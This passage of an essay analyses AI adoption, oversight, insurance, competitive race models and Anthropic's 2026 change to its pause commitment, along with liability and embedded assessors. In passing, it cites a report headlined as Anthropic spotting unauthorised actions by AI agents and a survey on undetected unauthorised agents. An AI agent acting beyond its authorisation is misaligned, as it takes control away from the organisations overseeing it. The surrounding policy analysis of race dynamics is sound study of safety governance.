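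The insurer also has a reason to find out whether the tool is safe, because it loses money if it accepts a meaningless label as proof of quality. It can inspect systems, charge careless users more and refuse to cover the worst, which helps buyers who can't judge a system themselves.

People who think oversight encourages adoption point to older technologies. After a series of steam boiler explosions, businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, founded a company in 1866 that inspected the boilers it insured. In 1894 the electrical engineer William Merrill started what became Underwriters Laboratories, with support from insurers who feared electrical fires. It tested products and set standards that manufacturers could design to. These examples show that insurers can pay for useful oversight, but factories would have wanted steam and electricity anyway, so it's hard to say how much oversight sped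 up adoption.

AI may also be harder to insure than boilers. A boiler changes little between inspections, but a supplier can update a model overnight. Insurers need failure rates to set prices, and few reliable rates exist for AI. Boilers also generally explode one at a time, whereas one faulty update can affect every clinic that uses the same model. If it causes a $5 million claim at each of 1,000 clinics, an insurer covering them all owes $5 billion. Insurance can also make a clinic less careful, unless the policy requires checks or makes the clinic pay part of each claim.

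### Adoption without much oversight

Companies have adopted AI quickly even where oversight is weak, which suggests they aren't waiting for good oversight before they use it. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from large organisations were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. In an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives, reported by EconoTimes, 77% said adoption was outpacing their organisation's ability to govern AI.

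Companies don't always follow their AI governance policies. EY (2026) surveyed 202 senior decision-makers at large American public companies. Neely (2026) reports in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* that 98% had a formal AI governance policy, but 47% said their organisation had bypassed governance to meet a deadline. About a quarter couldn't detect unauthorised agents in their systems, and 36% had suffered an AI incident with serious effects.

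These surveys are strong evidence against the claim that businesses won't adopt AI until they trust its oversight. But adoption isn't the same as productive use, and better oversight might still lead businesses to use AI for more valuable work. KBI.Media's *AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and ROI, ISACA Research Find* (2026) reports a poll of more than 3,400 professionals by ISACA, an association for technology auditors and security staff. In the poll, 90% thought employees at their organisation used AI, but only 22% said the returns had met or exceeded expectations. Weak oversight may be one reason that share is so low, but the poll doesn't establish that.

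Employees also use AI that their employer hasn't approved. EconoTimes describes a survey of 1,200 business leaders by OneTrust, which sells governance software. In it, 96% said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project in the past year. A third said they had seen staff use unapproved AI because approved tools or processes weren't available quickly enough.

Such employees are evidently willing to use AI without their employer's assurance that it is safe, so a ban can leave a company with less oversight than a looser rule would. Suppose 500 employees use a chatbot, the company bans it, and 200 carry on secretly. The company loses the benefit of the chatbot for 300 people and can no longer see what the other 200 are doing with its data. If it had quickly approved a similar tool that recorded its use, it could have kept most of the benefit and seen much more of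 how employees were using AI.

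## Would a company gain from care if its rivals took less?

A company gains from being more careful than its rivals as long as the care improves its product or prevents losses it would bear itself. Beyond that point, it bears the delay while others get most of the benefit, so it has reason not to take more care unless its rivals do the same. Nobody has measured where that point lies for AI companies. In 2026 some paused work unilaterally, but Anthropic, which had committed to pausing whatever its rivals did, dropped that commitment.

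Suppose two AI companies sell to the same customers, and one delays a new model for three months to fix its faults. It loses $300 million in profit to its rival. The fixes prevent $1 billion in damage, of which the company would have borne $100 million. Leaving aside what customers lose by waiting, society is $1 billion better off, because the $300 million just moves from one company to the other. But the company that delayed is $200 million worse off. If both companies delayed, most customers would buy later. Each company might then lose $40 million in profit and avoid $100 million in damage, so both would gain.

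According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026), companies are trapped in this position when each does better by being careless whatever the others do, but all would do better if all were careful. The example meets both conditions. A company that prefers to be careful whenever its rivals are careful is not trapped in the same way, because it only needs to know whether they are.

### Racing to the Precipice

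*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

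If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety slightly makes a team more likely to win, but also makes a disaster more likely if it would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of s = μ / (e × n), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win anyway, and so has less to lose by cutting safety.

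The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams learn when they need to take risks. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but if everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks when a rival is close behind. With enmity e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Halving enmity cuts the risk of disaster for two fully informed teams from 42% to 23%.

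Adding teams makes the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

### What changes if safety first improves performance

Because the score is c − s, every precaution makes a team less likely to win. The model therefore assumes that safety reduces performance, which is the point in dispute. It shows how dangerous a race becomes under that assumption but provides no evidence for it.

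Suppose instead that the first precautions improve the product, for example by removing faults that annoy customers, and only later ones slow it down. Two equally capable companies, each with a capability of 100 points, might then have these scores:

| Safety level | Chance of disaster | Score if safety always subtracts | Score if safety first adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 75 | 115 |
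| 0.5 | 50% | 50 | 120 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 25 | 110 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 80 |

This example assumes that each company knows the other's capability, considers the other's success as bad as a disaster, and can change its safety level in tiny steps. If more safety always reduces performance, each company can win by being slightly less careful than the other, so both end up at zero safety and disaster is certain. If safety improves performance at first, competition leads both companies to settle at a safety level of 0.5, because a company that moved away from that level in either direction would lose.

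However, the resulting safety level of 0.5 is too low. Each company wins half the time and succeeds in half of those cases, so its chance of success is 25%. If both chose full safety, that chance would be 50%. But either could then win outright by cutting safety a little, so full safety would last only if something bound both companies to it.

Whether a company gains from taking more care than its rivals depends on the precaution. Automatic checks like Spotify's probably help a company compete, because they spare engineers from repairing broken code. Keeping a model's reasoning readable, however, may reduce the model's performance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that safer designs can reduce performance, though some may improve both safety and performance. It recommends measuring the trade-off under conditions as close as possible to real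 use.

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) use an adjustable parameter, θ, to set how performance affects safety. In their model, the odds of avoiding a disaster depend partly on performance raised to the power −θ. Suppose the odds are 9 to 1, a 90% chance of safety, and performance doubles while spending on safety stays the same. If θ is 1, the odds halve and the chance falls to about 82%. If θ is 0, the chance stays at 90%. If θ is −1, the odds double and the chance rises to about 95%. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ may be zero or negative where only safe products sell, as with driverless cars.

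A careless company may also get caught. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share a market in proportion to their speed, but a team found ignoring safety loses all its income for that round. Suppose carelessness doubles a team's speed against one careful rival, so that its share rises from a half to two-thirds. If precautions cost nothing, carelessness raises the team's expected income only if the chance of being found out is below 25%. Competition therefore rewards care only if customers learn about careless work.

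### When cheaper safety leads to more risk

Making safety easier to achieve does not always make AI safer. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and others modelled this problem, and Modeling Cooperation turned their work into an interactive tool. According to the tool, a safety breakthrough lets a company build the same product at lower risk, or a more capable product at the same risk as before. A company with close rivals may choose the more capable product.

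Suppose a company accepts a 5% chance of disaster to build a model that scores 100 on some measure of performance. A breakthrough cuts the risk of building that model to 2%, but also makes it possible to build one that scores 120 at a risk of 5%. If a rival will build the stronger model, the company may feel it has to do the same. The breakthrough then improves performance but leaves the risk at 5%.

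The result is different if companies are already at a limit beyond which extra performance is prohibitively expensive. If that limit is 100, the breakthrough lowers the risk to 2%. Small breakthroughs may therefore help most when companies care little about safety and have already reached that limit. In the model, a breakthrough can also raise the total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice.

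### What one company's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one company could achieve by slowing down alone. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on improving their AI. Arriving early raises a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all of them have at stake.

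A lab accepts another month's delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs (3), r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), π is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5), and κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning (0.075). With these values, the required reduction is about 8.3 percentage points. If one rule bound all three labs, none would gain or lose a lead by waiting, so a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough.

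In the main scenario, racing labs spend half their computing power on research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the best common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If one lab slows down that much alone, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance falls to 57%. One lab's restraint thus achieves 27% of the common rule's benefit.

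Gan also finds that racing labs offset part of the benefit of any improvement in safety research by speeding up. Making that research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their old pace. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%.

These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, but Gan also cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk from AI at 5% to 10%. When Gan starts from 25%, a common rule cuts the chance to about 4%. With a starting chance below about 12%, the model can't reproduce the assumed race. The best common rule allows only 0.06% of computing power for research, which is close to a complete halt. The calculation also leaves out what customers would lose by waiting for better models.

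Companies may sometimes slow down without a binding rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Both race if the danger of getting ahead of safety research is low, and both hold back out of self-interest if it is high. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

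Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong's result, that knowledge increases danger, differs because the teams in that model choose their safety level once. They can use knowledge only to decide when to take more risk, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to respond to a rival that speeds up.

### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment

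Under its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. In February 2026 the company replaced that promise with plans it expects to carry out on its own and recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It calls this a "collective action problem". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

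Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until it is at least as careful as they are. It makes no such promise if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to cut safety is greatest in the race models. Anthropic said in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

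Race models explain only part of the decision. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, and that one company might be unable to provide some safeguards needed for later models. It cited a RAND report in which the highest standard of security for model weights is described as "currently not possible". A company without rivals would have the same difficulty.

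Other events fit a model in which some care costs little. Anthropic introduced safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in 2025 at what it calls "reasonable costs", and reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies similar to its original one within months. International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused work in August after concluding that it could pose critical cybersecurity risks. OpenAI took this costly step without a common rule, as Anthropic did when it paused some training and evaluations, though a brief pause is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the lead.

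In November, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI, using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public, and quietly weakening its pledges. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

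An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had sought to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer could succeed commercially (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). If the critics are right that a reputation for safety attracts investors and staff, that reputation has commercial value. But a company may be able to take less care and still keep its reputation, unless outsiders can detect the change.

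Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising one company lowers the risk of disaster if the subsidy is so large that rivals can barely compete, because that company can then afford to spend heavily on safety. Subsidising a company that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes disaster more likely. Anthropic's strategy of trying to make the race safer by taking part is therefore easier to defend if it is much more careful than its rivals and can get well ahead. Its critics deny that it is careful enough, and close rivals would limit how much it could spend on safety.

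Investors add to the pressure. Mills reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over the next five years. The leading labs have to outpace competitors to earn a profit on that investment. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic's share offering raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. In Gan's model, a larger prize makes labs race harder. They put about 8% of their computing power into research if the prize is a quarter of the industry's value, 50% if it is half, and 95%, the most the model allows, if it is three-quarters.

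### Liability

In the example of the three-month delay, the company loses $300 million in profit to prevent $1 billion in damage. If the law made it pay for more than 30% of that damage, it would choose to delay. Its rival would be subject to the same law, so it would also have reason to delay. If victims could trace only half of the damage to the company, the law would have to make it pay for more than 60% of the traced damage before it would choose to delay. Liability therefore works better when companies keep good records, which help victims trace the damage.

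Liability is better suited to frequent, traceable harms than to the catastrophes that most worry Anthropic and its critics. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion in damage, and once it is bankrupt, further damage costs its shareholders nothing. In Gan's model, the labs race even though a catastrophe already wipes out everything they have at stake.

### Assessors inside the laboratories

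Companies can also let outsiders check what they are doing. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

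These arrangements could help a company that would be careful if it knew its rivals were careful too. METR works inside both companies, so it may be able to compare them. Regular reports could also make it harder to hide a sudden advance, though long publication delays would weaken that effect.

However, assessors don't remove the reward for being first. METR can only report what it finds, whereas a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices. Mills also describes a lack of trust in independent safety groups, because some have close ties to the industry and AI researchers share a pool of funders. If several companies rely on one assessor, anything it overlooks could go unnoticed at all of them.

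The White House accord has a similar weakness. Because it sets no limit on speed, Gan concludes that it would not slow the race.

### Do common rules protect incumbents?

A rule that applies to every company removes the disadvantage of being careful alone, but it may also protect the companies that are already ahead. Compliance costs burden small firms more, and a rule that slows everyone equally preserves the leader's advantage. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that a leaked draft bill from the company was not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law.

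The race models can't resolve this objection, because they treat having fewer competitors mainly as a benefit. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. The model leaves out prices, so it doesn't show what customers would lose if two companies controlled the market. Agreements between competitors also raise antitrust questions. Gan would keep standards for safety and the pace of research separate from any agreement on prices or output, but doesn't claim that exempting those standards from antitrust law would be harmless.

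The design of a rule affects how much it favours incumbents. Suppose the leading lab has 100 units of computing power and a follower has 40. If a rule lets each lab use 10% of its power for research, the leader can use 10 units and the follower only 4, so the follower will struggle to catch up. If the rule instead restricts only labs whose models have gone beyond what safety research can handle, the follower can keep working while the leader waits. Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, for example, the leader may pause until safety research or its rival catches up, while the follower races.

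Such a rule would be harder to enforce because regulators would have to measure both capability and safety, and Anthropic found even its own capability thresholds ambiguous. The leading company would also lose some of its advantage, so its willingness to accept the rule would be better evidence of its motives than its support for a rule that preserves its lead.
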